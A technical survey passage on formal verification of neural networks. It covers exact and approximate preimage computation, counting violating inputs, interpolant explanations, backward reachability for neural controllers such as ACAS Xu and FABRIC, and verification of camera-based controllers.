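One can compute the whole preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to the chosen output, instead of repeating a query to learn how common its witnesses are. With the preimage, one can check whether a given input belongs to it, measure how much of the region it fills, or look for its most extreme member. The preimage for the one-ReLU smoke alarm was a single triangle. In larger networks it can consist of many pieces, and their number determines which networks exact methods can handle.

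### Working backwards through a layer

*The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) shows how to compute the exact preimage of a polyhedron of outputs, meaning all the inputs that lead to those outputs, for piecewise linear networks. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, such as "the first label scores at least as high as the second". The preimage is always a union of polyhedra in the input space, and an algorithm can list them by working from the last layer to the first. Forets and Schilling credit the idea to Maire, who worked when most networks used smooth functions instead of ReLUs.

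Within each layer, the algorithm undoes the ReLUs first and the weighted sums second. The sums are the easier part. If the layer computes Wx + b and the permitted results y satisfy Cy ≤ d, then substitution gives the condition on x:

CWx ≤ d − Cb.

For an affine function, the inputs that lead to a chosen polyhedron of outputs also form a single polyhedron. In Forets and Schilling's example, the output −0.46x1 + 0.32x2 + 2 has to lie between 2 and 3, so the inputs form the band 0 ≤ −0.46x1 + 0.32x2 ≤ 1.

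The ReLUs multiply the number of pieces. Suppose x1 and x2 are the outputs of two ReLUs with inputs z1 and z2. Each input can be positive or not, which gives four cases.

- If both are positive, the ReLUs change nothing, and (z1, z2) has to lie in the band.
- If only z2 is positive, x1 is 0 and the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0.32z2 ≤ 1, so z2 can be at most 3.125.
- If only z1 is positive, −0.46z1 would have to be at least 0, which is impossible. This piece is empty.
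- If neither is positive, both outputs are 0. The point (0, 0) lies in the band, so every such pair (z1, z2) belongs to the preimage.

Three pieces remain, and the algorithm carries each back through the previous layer, where it can split again. A network with k layers of n ReLUs can produce on the order of 2^(kn) pieces. Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022), in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, solve a separate system of inequalities for each combination of signs and conclude that the exponential running time rules out large networks. Most of the pieces are empty, as Forets and Schilling noticed in networks with many ReLUs per layer, but a program still has to check this.

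On a small network, the exact answer can reveal how far the network departs from the function it was trained to approximate. Forets and Schilling trained a network with six ReLUs on 100 points of the parabola x²/20, with x between −20 and 20, where the parabola never exceeds 20. They then asked which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, which is hard to answer by testing because nobody knows where to look. The preimage consists of two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. For the real parabola, the intervals are −45.83 to −44.72 and 44.72 to 45.83.

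The network has therefore learned to give large outputs on both sides, but they occur much too far out and without the parabola's symmetry. This happens because its weights make it follow a single straight line with a slope of about 1.65 for x above about 13, while the parabola keeps getting steeper. Forets and Schilling also showed that the preimage of "at most 0" is empty, which proves that the network never gives a negative output.

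Another way to keep the number of pieces from growing too large is to train a model whose preimages are simple by design. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (Hess and Feuerriegel, 2026) uses a model that takes the minimum of several functions, each of which rises with the distance from its own centre. The inputs that score below any chosen level then form a union of ellipsoids, at most one for each function. This doesn't help with ordinary networks that are already trained, for which approximation is usually the only option.

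### Inner and outer approximations of a parking network

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, illustrate their approximation method with a network that assigns parking spaces. Its two inputs, each from 0 to 2, are the coordinates of a position in a square. Each quarter of the square contains one parking lot, and the network's four outputs are scores for the lots. The network has two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs each. They want to find which positions the network labels as lot 1.

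The correct answer to the parking task is the square where both coordinates are between 0 and 1, but the trained network may not reproduce it exactly. Its 20 ReLUs allow about a million combinations of signs. An exact method by Matoba and Fleuret took 52 minutes to find the preimage, which consists of only 10 polytopes (polyhedra of finite size).

PREMAP, a program by Zhang and colleagues, uses linear bounds instead. A position gets the label "lot 1" when y1 − y2, y1 − y3 and y1 − y4 are all at least 0. For each difference, the program computes a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound over the region.

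The inner approximation consists of the positions where all three lower functions are at least 0. The true differences are also at least 0 there, so the label must be lot 1. If any upper function is negative at a position, the corresponding true difference is negative too, so the label cannot be lot 1. Removing all such positions leaves the outer approximation, which contains the whole preimage.

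Before any splitting, the upper functions for lot 1 gave three conditions:

- 12.23x1 + x2 ≤ 15.18
- 0.01x1 + x2 ≤ 1.18
- 1.06x1 + x2 ≤ 2.24

The position (0.5, 1.5) violates the second condition, so the network can't label it lot 1. The position (1, 1) meets all three conditions, but one of the lower functions requires 4.12x1 − x2 to be at most 2.98, and its value there is 3.12. So (1, 1) lies inside the outer approximation but outside the inner one, and these bounds don't determine its label.

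Every point in the inner approximation is a witness, so the approximation's volume is a lower bound on the preimage's volume. This bound can prove a claim such as "the network labels at least 90% of this square as lot 1". Inputs outside the inner approximation may still produce the chosen output. The outer approximation contains every witness, so any input outside it produces a different output, and if it is empty, the query is unsatisfiable. However, even a large outer approximation may contain no witnesses.

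PREMAP tightens the bounds by dividing the region into parts, as branch and bound does. It draws random points in each part to estimate the gap in volume between the current polytope and the true preimage, then splits the part with the largest gap. Because the aim is to cover volume, this choice differs from that of an ordinary verifier, which would concentrate on the part where the worst case might lie. PREMAP also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to make an inner polytope larger or an outer one smaller.

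The program tries halving the range of each input and keeps the most promising cut. For inner approximations, every candidate polytope may be empty at the start, in which case all the cuts score zero and can't be compared. Zhang and colleagues therefore also give credit to sampled points that come close to satisfying the bounds. On the control networks, this reduced the computing time for inner approximations by 51% on average. For images, which have hundreds of inputs, the program splits on ReLUs instead and picks the one that divides the part most evenly.

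The random points only guide the search. Each polytope comes from valid linear bounds, so a poor sample can make the approximation coarser but not incorrect.

| Network | Inner polytopes | Inner coverage | Seconds | Outer polytopes | Outer coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, lot 1 | 4 | 95.7% | 1.1 | 4 | 109.2% | 1.1 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (average of 9) | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 | 1 | 104.1% | 1.0 |
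| Balancing a pole on a cart | 66 | 75.5% | 30.6 | 22 | 124.6% | 11.5 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97 | 75.1% | 76.2 | 90 | 124.9% | 72.3 |
| Joining an aircraft formation | 677 | 75.0% | 589.9 | 43 | 124.4% | 41.5 |

Coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples. An inner approximation therefore stays below 100% and an outer one above it. The program stopped once it reached a target, which was 90% (inner) or 110% (outer) for the first two rows and 75% or 125% for the others. The coverage columns mostly reflect these targets, so the number of polytopes and the time are better signs of difficulty. The exact method needed 131 polytopes and 106 minutes on average for the aircraft networks in the second row, and it could not handle the three larger controllers.

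The method quickly reaches its limits on images. Zhang and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits with six layers of 100 ReLUs and let every pixel change by up to epsilon, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.07, the program needed 40 polytopes and 29 seconds to cover three quarters of the inputs that the network still labels correctly. At 0.09, it needed 563 polytopes and six minutes. When they instead let a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the centre take any values, 678 polytopes covered only 43%.

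Even so, a partial preimage can be more useful than a verifier's one-word answer. For the pole-balancing network, alpha-beta-CROWN reported after 7 seconds that a requirement failed somewhere in the region. PREMAP took 4 seconds to return two polytopes in which the requirement holds, and these covered about 95% of the inputs that satisfy it. For one digit with changes of up to 0.04, the verifier returned "unknown" after more than four minutes, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to produce two polytopes that covered an estimated 100% of the region, based on samples. This estimate does not prove that the digit's label is safe, because a witness could still exist in a part of the region that the samples missed.

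### What share of the inputs leads to an output

Often an engineer mainly wants to know how large the preimage is. Two networks may both violate a requirement, one on half of the allowed inputs and the other on a handful, and a verifier gives the same answer for both. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore count the violating inputs instead of only checking whether one exists. Dividing this count by the number of allowed inputs gives the violation rate.

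An exact count needs only an ordinary verifier and two queries for each part of the region. The algorithm uses one query to check whether any input there meets the condition, and the other to check whether any input fails it. If no input meets the condition, the part adds nothing to the count. If no input fails it, the whole part counts. If some inputs meet it and others fail it, the algorithm cuts the part in half and repeats both queries on each half.

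With continuous inputs and a slanted boundary, as in the smoke alarm, this process would never end, because some box always straddles the line. Marzari and colleagues therefore count inputs with a fixed number of decimal places. In their example, two inputs between 0 and 1 with two decimal places each give 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The small network violates its requirement on 8,951 of them, or 87.7%.

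Counting witnesses is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a nonzero count means that one does. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting them is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. Their proof reuses the translation of 3-SAT puzzles into networks. Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one witness, so a program that counted witnesses quickly could also quickly count the solutions of any such puzzle. Computing the exact preimage is #P-hard for the same reason.

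The approximate method CountingProVe estimates how many inputs in a region lead to the chosen output by counting them in a small part of the region and scaling up. It samples some of these inputs, cuts the region at their median so that each side holds about half the sample, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining part is small enough for an exact count, which is multiplied by 2^s to estimate the total. The estimate is correct on average even if the cuts are uneven, because each side has the same chance of being kept.

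A single run can still be far off, so the method divides each estimate by a safety factor of 2^β, repeats the procedure t times and reports the smallest result. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an estimate is more than 2^β times the true count is at most 2^(−β). The reported figure is too high only if this happens in all t runs. With β = 1 and ten runs, the chance of that is below 0.1%. The result is a lower limit on the violation rate with a known probability of error.

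Sampling can also produce a list of regions. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that divides the inputs into boxes and accepts a box as safe if n random points in it all behave safely. The guarantee is that, with probability α, at most a share 1 − R of the points in each accepted box is unsafe. For a result with up to m boxes, this requires

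n ≥ log(1 − α^(1/m)) / log(R).

With 1,000 boxes and both α and R at 0.99, the formula gives 1,146 points per box. If more than 1% of a box were unsafe, the chance that all 1,146 points would miss the unsafe part is about one in 100,000. The chance of this happening in any of the 1,000 boxes stays below 1%.

This guarantee is weaker than a verifier's proof, because up to 1% of an accepted box may be unsafe and we don't learn where. If the smoke alarm's threshold were raised to 0.99, the method would accept the whole square as alarm-free about 94% of the time, and its guarantee would still hold.

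In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) avoid this weakness by using sampled boxes only during training. They train a network to mark the states from which a machine can stay safe, and use the boxes to find regions where the marking is wrong. They check each sampled state exactly before training on it, and a verifier makes the final check. On a simulated robot arm, the verified region contained 70% of the truly safe states, compared with 49% when a local search supplied single violations. For the pole on a cart, the boxes did not increase coverage (45% against 46%), which the researchers attribute to a curved boundary that boxes fit poorly.

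A violation rate also weights all inputs equally, and Marzari and colleagues interpret it as the probability of a violation for an input drawn uniformly from the region. Real encounters between aircraft are not spread evenly over all distances and angles, so with a rate of 1%, violations could occur every day or almost never.

### A guaranteed region around one input

Most people who ask why a network made a particular decision need only a region that contains their own input and in which the decision is certain to stay the same, rather than the whole preimage. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) derives such a region from a proof.

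The method begins with two formulas. For the smoke alarm at (0.2, 0.2), formula A fixes the input at x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.2. Formula B describes a different decision, in which the alarm sounds. It also requires the network's equations to hold and both features to lie between 0 and 1. The two formulas can't both be true, because the alarm doesn't sound at (0.2, 0.2). A solver proves this quickly, since A leaves no feature free.

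William Craig published a theorem in 1957 showing that whenever two formulas contradict each other, there is a third formula, called an interpolant, with three properties.

- A implies the interpolant, so the original input lies in the region that the interpolant describes.
- The interpolant contradicts B, so no allowed input in that region gets a different decision.
- It uses only variables that occur in both A and B. These are the input features, so the description never refers to the network's hidden values.

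The guarantee comes from the second property. It covers every point of the region, including points far from any data.

The solver constructs the interpolant from the proof that A and B conflict. In the toy case, the proof has two branches. If the ReLU outputs 0, there is no alarm, so B contradicts itself. If the ReLU's input is positive, an alarm requires x1 + x2 to exceed 1.5, but A sets the sum to 0.4. Any threshold on the sum from 0.4 to 1.5 therefore separates A and B.

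Labbaf and colleagues compare five algorithms that place this threshold differently. One keeps it on A's side and would return "x1 + x2 is at most 0.4", while its counterpart keeps it on B's side and would return "x1 + x2 is at most 1.5". Another picks a value in between. Logicians call the narrower condition stronger because it rules out more inputs. The weaker condition is usually better for an explanation because it covers more inputs.

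A condition on a single feature can also guarantee the same decision. If x1 is at most 0.5, there is no alarm, because x2 can't exceed 1. The table compares the possible descriptions.

| Description of "no alarm" | Share of the square it covers |
|---|---|
| x1 = 0.2 | 0% (a line) |
| x1 at most 0.5 | 50% |
| x1 and x2 both at most 0.75 | 56.25% |
| x1 + x2 at most 1.5 | 87.5% |

The third row is the largest box that contains no alarm, so separate limits on the two features can't cover a larger region without including an alarm. The last row gives the exact condition for no alarm. It shows that a high reading on one sensor doesn't trigger an alarm as long as the other is low enough, which "x1 is at most 0.5" leaves out. With more ReLUs, an interpolant normally covers only part of the preimage.

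Labbaf and colleagues implemented this method in SpEXplAIn, a tool built on the general-purpose logic solver OpenSMT. According to USI, the University of Lugano, where the researchers developed it, the tool can also call Marabou to compute explanations made of intervals. They tested it on a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical features, using data on 303 patients. The network has one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The table gives averages per patient.

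| Type of explanation | Features no longer fixed | Number of conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some features at exact values | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant (weak) | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The interpolant is the fastest of the three because it needs only one proof, while the others query the solver again for each feature they try to release. A second network assigns people to seven obesity levels from 15 features and has hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons. On this network, the weak algorithm released every feature in 0.3 seconds on average, and the strong one released 72% of them. The strongest of the five algorithms released none on either network, so it returned only the patient's own values.

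A released feature may still be able to vary only slightly, so these percentages do not measure the size of a region. When Labbaf and colleagues compared the interpolant's region with the interval region for the same patient, the two consistently overlapped, but neither contained the other. To guarantee a larger region, they started the interpolation from the intervals instead of the single patient, which took 2.5 seconds on average.

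The running time depends on the shape of the network. Labbaf and colleagues compared SpEXplAIn with VeriX, a tool that finds sufficient sets of pixels by querying a verifier once per pixel. As they enlarged the images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, VeriX's time rose steeply while SpEXplAIn's stayed fairly stable. As they added hidden layers, SpEXplAIn slowed more than VeriX, probably because its solver has no shortcuts designed for neural networks.

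The guarantee covers the network's behavior, not its medical accuracy. In one example, the explanation links a high predicted risk to greater age and lower blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues list this among the relations that resemble real-world phenomena, but doctors usually treat high blood pressure as the danger. The relation certainly holds for this network near this patient, and a cardiologist might well take it as a reason to distrust the network. Labbaf and colleagues call their explanations more meaningful than earlier ones because of their shapes and the relations they capture, but they did not test them with doctors.

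### Reading a region with many dimensions

A correct description of a region can still be too long for anyone to understand a decision by reading it. The inner approximation for the aircraft formation is a list of 677 polytopes. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the weak interpolants contain 209 conditions on average, over 784 pixels.

For some purposes, a program can use the list without a person's help. It can instantly check whether a new input satisfies the list, warn an operator when a machine leaves the guaranteed region, or find the cheapest design inside it. These uses are valuable but closer to monitoring and engineering than to explanation.

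When a person has to read the result, the first step is to shorten it. Many conditions in an interpolant are unnecessary for the proof, and deleting them also enlarges the region. For the heart-attack network, Labbaf and colleagues deleted conditions from the strong interpolants until no more could be removed. This reduced the average number of conditions from 51 to 3.8, few enough for a doctor to read. But the time per patient rose from 0.04 to 17 seconds, and the procedure exceeded the two-hour limit on the obesity and digit data.

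A second remedy is to draw the region for two features at a time, as either a slice or a projection. A slice fixes all the other features at the patient's values. It is exact, but it gives no information about patients who differ in those other features. A projection includes a pair of values if some choice of the other features makes the decision certain, so it can make the region look far too large. In the toy network, the projection of "x1 + x2 is at most 1.5" onto x1 is the whole range from 0 to 1, although x1 = 1 is in the region only when x2 is at most 0.5. For the heart-attack network, the projections of the weakest interpolants always filled the entire picture, even though the explanations didn't cover the whole space.

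If the user cares about two features from the start, SpEXplAIn can hold the others fixed and enlarge the region only in those two directions. After full shortening, this left an average of 9.4 conditions, compared with 17.4 for a slice through the general explanation, and took a third of the time. The resulting pictures followed the network's true boundary closely, even where it was not convex.

*Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) applies classical geometry to the same problem. According to Kolárik and colleagues, the approach can extract the region's longest diameter, a significant linear relation between features, or the point nearest to the origin. For a digit image, that point is the darkest picture in the region, and the network still gives it the same label. Pixels much darker than in the original had a lot of room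 to change, while those that stay bright matter more to the guarantee. Kolárik and colleagues found these pictures smoother and easier to interpret with the strong algorithm than with the weak one, although the weak algorithm's regions cover more inputs.

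## Which starting states lead a neural controller into danger

A controller makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the input for the next. A region of inputs that guarantees one decision therefore doesn't guarantee what happens afterwards, so an engineer needs to know which starting states can eventually lead to a crash.

### A controller that brakes too weakly

Suppose a cart on a track from 0 to 10 drifts 2 units towards the far end at every step, and a small network pushes it back once it has passed 6:

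next x = x + 2 − 0.5 × ReLU(x − 6).

Positions of 9 or more are dangerous. Four fifths of the track is safe for the next step. From 6 or below, the cart moves to 8 at most. Above 6, the formula for its next position simplifies to 0.5x + 5, which reaches 9 only if x is at least 8.

To look further ahead, one repeats the calculation with the dangerous starts as the new target.

| Steps before danger | Starting positions |
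|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 10 |
| 2 | 6 to 10 |
| 3 | 4 to 10 |
| 4 | 2 to 10 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 |

Every starting state leads to danger within five steps. A cart at 0 moves to 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 9. The push cancels the drift only at x = 10, where the cart is already in danger. If the push were twice as strong, every cart beyond 6 would move to exactly 8, and no starting state would lead to danger.

Backward reachability computes the set of states from which the network and the physical motion together lead into a dangerous target set in one step, then repeats the calculation to go further back. A network generally can't be run in reverse, because a ReLU output of 0 can come from any negative input. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by treating the earlier state as an unknown. For each coordinate of that state, a solver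 finds the smallest and largest values from which the next state can lie in the target. These limits form a box that contains every state that can lead to the target in one step.

Most research on controllers instead works forwards, computing the reachable set after each step. Rober and colleagues give an example where this fails. A robot passes an obstacle on one side or the other, depending on where it starts. A single box around all its possible positions spans both routes and so includes the obstacle, although the robot never hits it. Working backwards from the obstacle gives the states that could lead to a collision, and none of them are starting positions, which proves the robot safe.

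### States that may crash and states that must

Real systems also face disturbances. Suppose a gust shifts each new position of the cart by anything from −0.5 to 0.5. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sets of states. The "may" set contains the states from which at least one sequence of disturbances leads to the target in a given number of steps, and the "must" set contains those from which every sequence does.

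For the cart, the may set starts at 7 for one step, 4.5 for two and 2 for three, and it covers the whole track for four. The must set stays at 9 to 10 for any number of steps, because a steady gust of −0.5 keeps any cart that starts below 9 from reaching that range. A cart may therefore end up in danger from any starting position, but this is certain only if it starts in danger.

The exact may and must sets can't be computed for most systems, so it matters whether an approximation is too large or too small. Proving safety requires an outer approximation of the may set for the dangerous states. If a starting region doesn't overlap with this approximation, none of its states can lead to danger. To prove that the system will reach a goal, we need an inner approximation of the must set for that goal, because every state in it is certain to lead there.

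Confusing the two sets can hide a danger. An engineer who checked the cart against the must set would approve a start at 8, although a gust could carry it to 9.5. Two months before the FABRIC paper, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) defined only the must set in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* and used it for both reaching goals and avoiding danger. But their calculation allows for any disturbance that leads to the target, so it bounds the may set. That short paper outlines the methods, and the benchmark results followed in the FABRIC paper.

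### Tracing aircraft collisions back to their start

A proof about single decisions can establish little about a whole encounter, as the ACAS Xu networks show. All 42 networks tested passed the head-on requirement, but *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports encounters in which the networks steer an aircraft into a near collision, even assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

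The analysis began with every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. Rounding positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks limited these collision states to about 1.27 million groups. For each group, a program computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under a given turn command. It then ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the states for which the networks produced that command. The program repeated this until no states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, a distance at which the system is not yet active.

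The search usually found a dangerous start in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such starts without rounding and confirmed that the original networks also failed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back. In another, the command switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. The backward search had produced a complete history of the failure, which an engineer could use to form a hypothesis about the network.

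Random simulation rarely finds starting states that lead to a near collision. When the altitude difference was changing, 150 million simulated encounters contained only about seven near collisions. The backward method also proved, in 32 minutes, that no start leads to a near collision when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. That proof covers only the system with rounded inputs, whereas the failures also occur in the original system.

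### How errors grow from step to step

Bak and Tran could compute each earlier set exactly because the motion is linear once the turn command is fixed. Other methods usually put a box around the set at every step. The box includes some states outside the true set, and the next step is computed from those states too.

A square that turns by 45 degrees per step illustrates the problem. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area. Turning this box in the next step and drawing another around it doubles the area again, although the original square has turned by 90 degrees and fits its first outline exactly. After eight steps, a full circle, the box has 256 times the square's area. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect.

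Approximating the network adds further error. In an example from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), the margin of error for the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

One remedy is to solve for several steps at once and draw a box only around the final result. For the turning square, this removes the error after two steps. But the solver must then handle a copy of the network for every step, which soon becomes slow. *OVERT* (2021) combines the two approaches. For example, it computes nine quick boxes, then computes a tighter set for step 10 directly from the box at step 1. The method in *TTT* (2024) chooses the mixture automatically.

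Another remedy is to repeat the step over a smaller region. For the cart without gusts, a verifier that starts with the whole track might use 0 as a lower bound for ReLU(x − 6). The next position is then at most x + 2, so the dangerous starts lie between 7 and 10. On this smaller range the ReLU is always active and equals x − 6, so a second pass gives the correct answer, 8 to 10. Everett and others introduced this refinement for systems with linear motion, and Akinwande and colleagues extended it to nonlinear motion for FABRIC.

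### Working from both ends with FABRIC

Akinwande and colleagues tested their methods on a cart (four state variables), a simplified car (four) and the orientation of an aircraft (six). They first computed outer approximations for five steps back from the dangerous states and compared them with those from the method of Rober and colleagues. The table shows the results for the medium-sized networks.

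| System | Earlier method: seconds | Earlier method: volume | With refinement: seconds | With refinement: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 1.1 | 0.139 | 5.2 | 0.041 |
| Car | 4,981 | 1,700 | 125 | 42 |
| Aircraft | 1,903 | 373,000 | 1,060 | 125 |

A smaller volume is better because it rules out more starting states. For the aircraft, the earlier method's box was 63% as large as the operating domain, while the refined box was about 0.02% as large. Part of the difference comes from the 15-minute limit on each solver call, which the earlier method often reached.

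For inner approximations, the researchers sample points in the outer box, keep those that reach the goal and fit a large box among them. Samples can't prove anything about the points between them, so the program then runs an ordinary forward analysis of the candidate box. If the resulting overestimate of where the box leads lies inside the goal, every state in the box must reach the goal. The sets found this way were small; for the cart, the method that did best overall certified a box with about 1/400 of the goal's volume. BURNS, an earlier tool, found a larger set for the cart but nothing usable for the car or the aircraft.

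FABRIC computes forwards from the starting region for most of the time steps and backwards from the target for the rest. The system will reach the goal if the last forward set lies inside the inner approximation computed backwards from the goal. It is safe if no forward set touches the dangerous states and the last one also avoids the outer approximations computed backwards from them. Without gusts, carts that start between 0 and 1 are between 4 and 5 after two steps, entirely within the set of positions that lead to danger three steps later.

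The next table gives times in seconds for the medium-sized networks. One forward run proves both arrival and safety, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | Forward only, both proofs | FABRIC, arrival | FABRIC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Car | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Aircraft | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

FABRIC took about half as long on the car for both proofs together, but nearly twice as long on the aircraft and more than seven times as long on the cart. The researchers chose by hand how many steps to run forward and how many backward. For the car's 50 steps, they chose 47 forward and 3 backward.

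### Why a simulated robot fell

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) applies backward reachability to a failure that has already happened. It computes inner and outer approximations together, for networks that use Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs. Each polynomial's value always lies between its smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients, so bounds are quick to compute.

The program encloses each polynomial between two parallel lines. This makes the linear bounds for the whole network parallel too, and the gap between them is a sum with one term per neuron. When a region remains undecided, the program can therefore estimate which split would narrow the gap most. It also works backwards through the layers to discard inputs that cannot reach the target.

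Albool and Shoukry trained such a network to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. The robot fell in 8 of 50 runs, and they analysed five of the falls. For each one, they went back up to 20 steps, or one second, and drew a box around the recorded state. They asked which states in the box lead to a forward tilt of at least 1 radian at the time of the fall. The analysis gives an inner set of states from which the robot is certain to fall, and an outer set that contains every state from which it could fall. If the inner set filled the box, small changes to the robot's posture or speed at that moment would not have prevented the fall.

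These guarantees apply to a linear approximation of the robot's motion around the recorded path, combined with the exact network. They don't cover the simulator, where a foot may touch the ground at a different moment. Albool and Shoukry therefore replayed sampled states in the simulator, which can test the approximation but can't prove that it is accurate.

On image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, the single-pass method's average inner coverage ranged from 2% to 85% of the true set, and generally fell as the networks became wider. A baseline with linear bounds and a similar time budget found no inner set in any of 108 runs. PREMAP was not compared because its published version requires ReLUs, so the results don't establish whether PREMAP or the single-pass method is better.

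### Correcting a safety certificate during training

Most of these methods cover only a fixed number of steps. A safety certificate can cover an unlimited number by checking only one. It marks a set of states. None of the marked states is dangerous, and each one leads to another marked state. For the cart with the stronger push, "x is at most 8" is such a certificate. Whenever the position is at most 8, the next position is too, so a cart that starts there can never reach 9.

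When a proposed certificate is wrong, the violations show where to correct it. With the original, weaker push, "x is at most 8.5" fails for every position above 7, because a cart there moves past 8.5. Lowering the limit to 7 creates new violations at positions above 5. Further corrections eventually rule out the whole track, which is correct because no starting position is safe.

Clement and colleagues automate such corrections for certificates that are themselves neural networks. Their program looks for violations by sampling states from boxes. To form the boxes, it labels the sampled states that violate either condition and trains a group of decision trees to separate them from the rest. If the boxes yield too few violations for retraining, the program searches near earlier violations. The verifier runs only after several rounds without a violation, and any violation it finds is used for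 retraining.

On the simulated robot arm, the boxes led to a verified certificate after about 2,130 rounds, while plain random sampling produced none within 5,000. The difference was smaller on a pendulum, which has only two state variables: 1,563 rounds with the boxes and 1,934 with random sampling.

Clement and colleagues then used a certificate to protect a small racing car. Before each steering command, the program predicts the next state and replaces the command if that state is unmarked. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time and the backup controller crashed four times. The protected car never crashed, but the program replaced the command 58% of the time on average. The proof assumes a learned model of the car's motion is exact for the marked states. It doesn't cover the steering delay in these tests or the emergency braking that the researchers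 added for states outside the certificate.

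## Asking about situations seen through a camera

The aircraft and robot controllers described so far received distances, angles and speeds as numbers, so an engineer could write a dangerous situation as a few inequalities. A network that steers by camera receives only pixels. TaxiNet, for example, estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from pictures taken from its wing. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement for it was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line.

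Nobody knows how to write "the aircraft is left of the centre line" or "there is a pedestrian ahead" as limits on pixel brightness. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) give the example of a car 5 metres ahead. The pixels depend on that distance, but also on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

An engineer could let every pixel take any value and search for images that produce an unwanted output. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that such a search always finds witnesses, but that these images, such as ones without any texture, are far from anything seen in practice, and experts reject them. The network does give the unwanted output for these images, but they don't show whether it could do so for an image of a real road.

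Small regions around real photographs avoid this problem but cover too little. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that the regions a verifier could prove safe around reference images were too small to contain the images in a test set. Proofs around a thousand photographs of pedestrians would therefore probably not cover the next photograph. Researchers have instead trained another component to describe the situation, so the proof also depends on that component.

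### A classifier that recognises the situation

Cheng and colleagues examined a network developed by Audi that suggests where a car should drive next and serves as a backup to a system that detects objects and lane markings. They asked whether any image of a road bending right could make the network suggest steering left.

People label images by whether the road bends right. A small classifier then learns to recognise these bends from the neuron values in one of the network's late layers, instead of from the pixels. The verifier searches for neuron values that make the classifier output "bends right" and the network's remaining layers output "steer left". The query can leave out all the earlier layers, which makes it far smaller.

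Leaving out the earlier layers is sound. Every image produces some set of values in the late layer, so if no values meet both conditions, no image does either. But a witness is now a set of neuron values that may not correspond to any image.

Suppose the late layer has two neurons, a and b. The classifier recognises a right bend when b is at least 0.5, and the steering output is a − b, with positive values meaning left. If the neurons can take any value, a = 2 and b = 0.5 is a witness for a sharp left turn. But if a never exceeded 0.6 on the training images, the verifier can use 0.6 as an upper limit. With this limit, the output in a right bend is at most 0.1, which rules out a sharp left turn but still allows steering straight ahead, for example with a = b = 0.5.

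Cheng and colleagues recorded such limits on images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, in different weather and lanes. They also recorded how far neighbouring neurons differed, because separate limits on each neuron were often too loose. A new image could exceed the limits, so the car needs a monitor to warn the driver or another system when one does. Within these limits, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight, and suspected that the network itself was the main reason.

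The proof also relies on the classifier, which may miss some right bends. If γ is the share of all images in which the classifier misses a right bend, Cheng and colleagues give the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ, provided that the network behaved safely on any labelled images that the classifier missed. This figure can mislead when the situation is rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian and the classifier never recognises one. Then γ is only 0.1%, and the query is unsatisfiable for any network because no input meets its first condition. The guarantee would have a probability of 99.9% even though nothing had been proved about how the network responds to pedestrians. The classifier's recall, the share of pedestrian images it recognises, is more informative.

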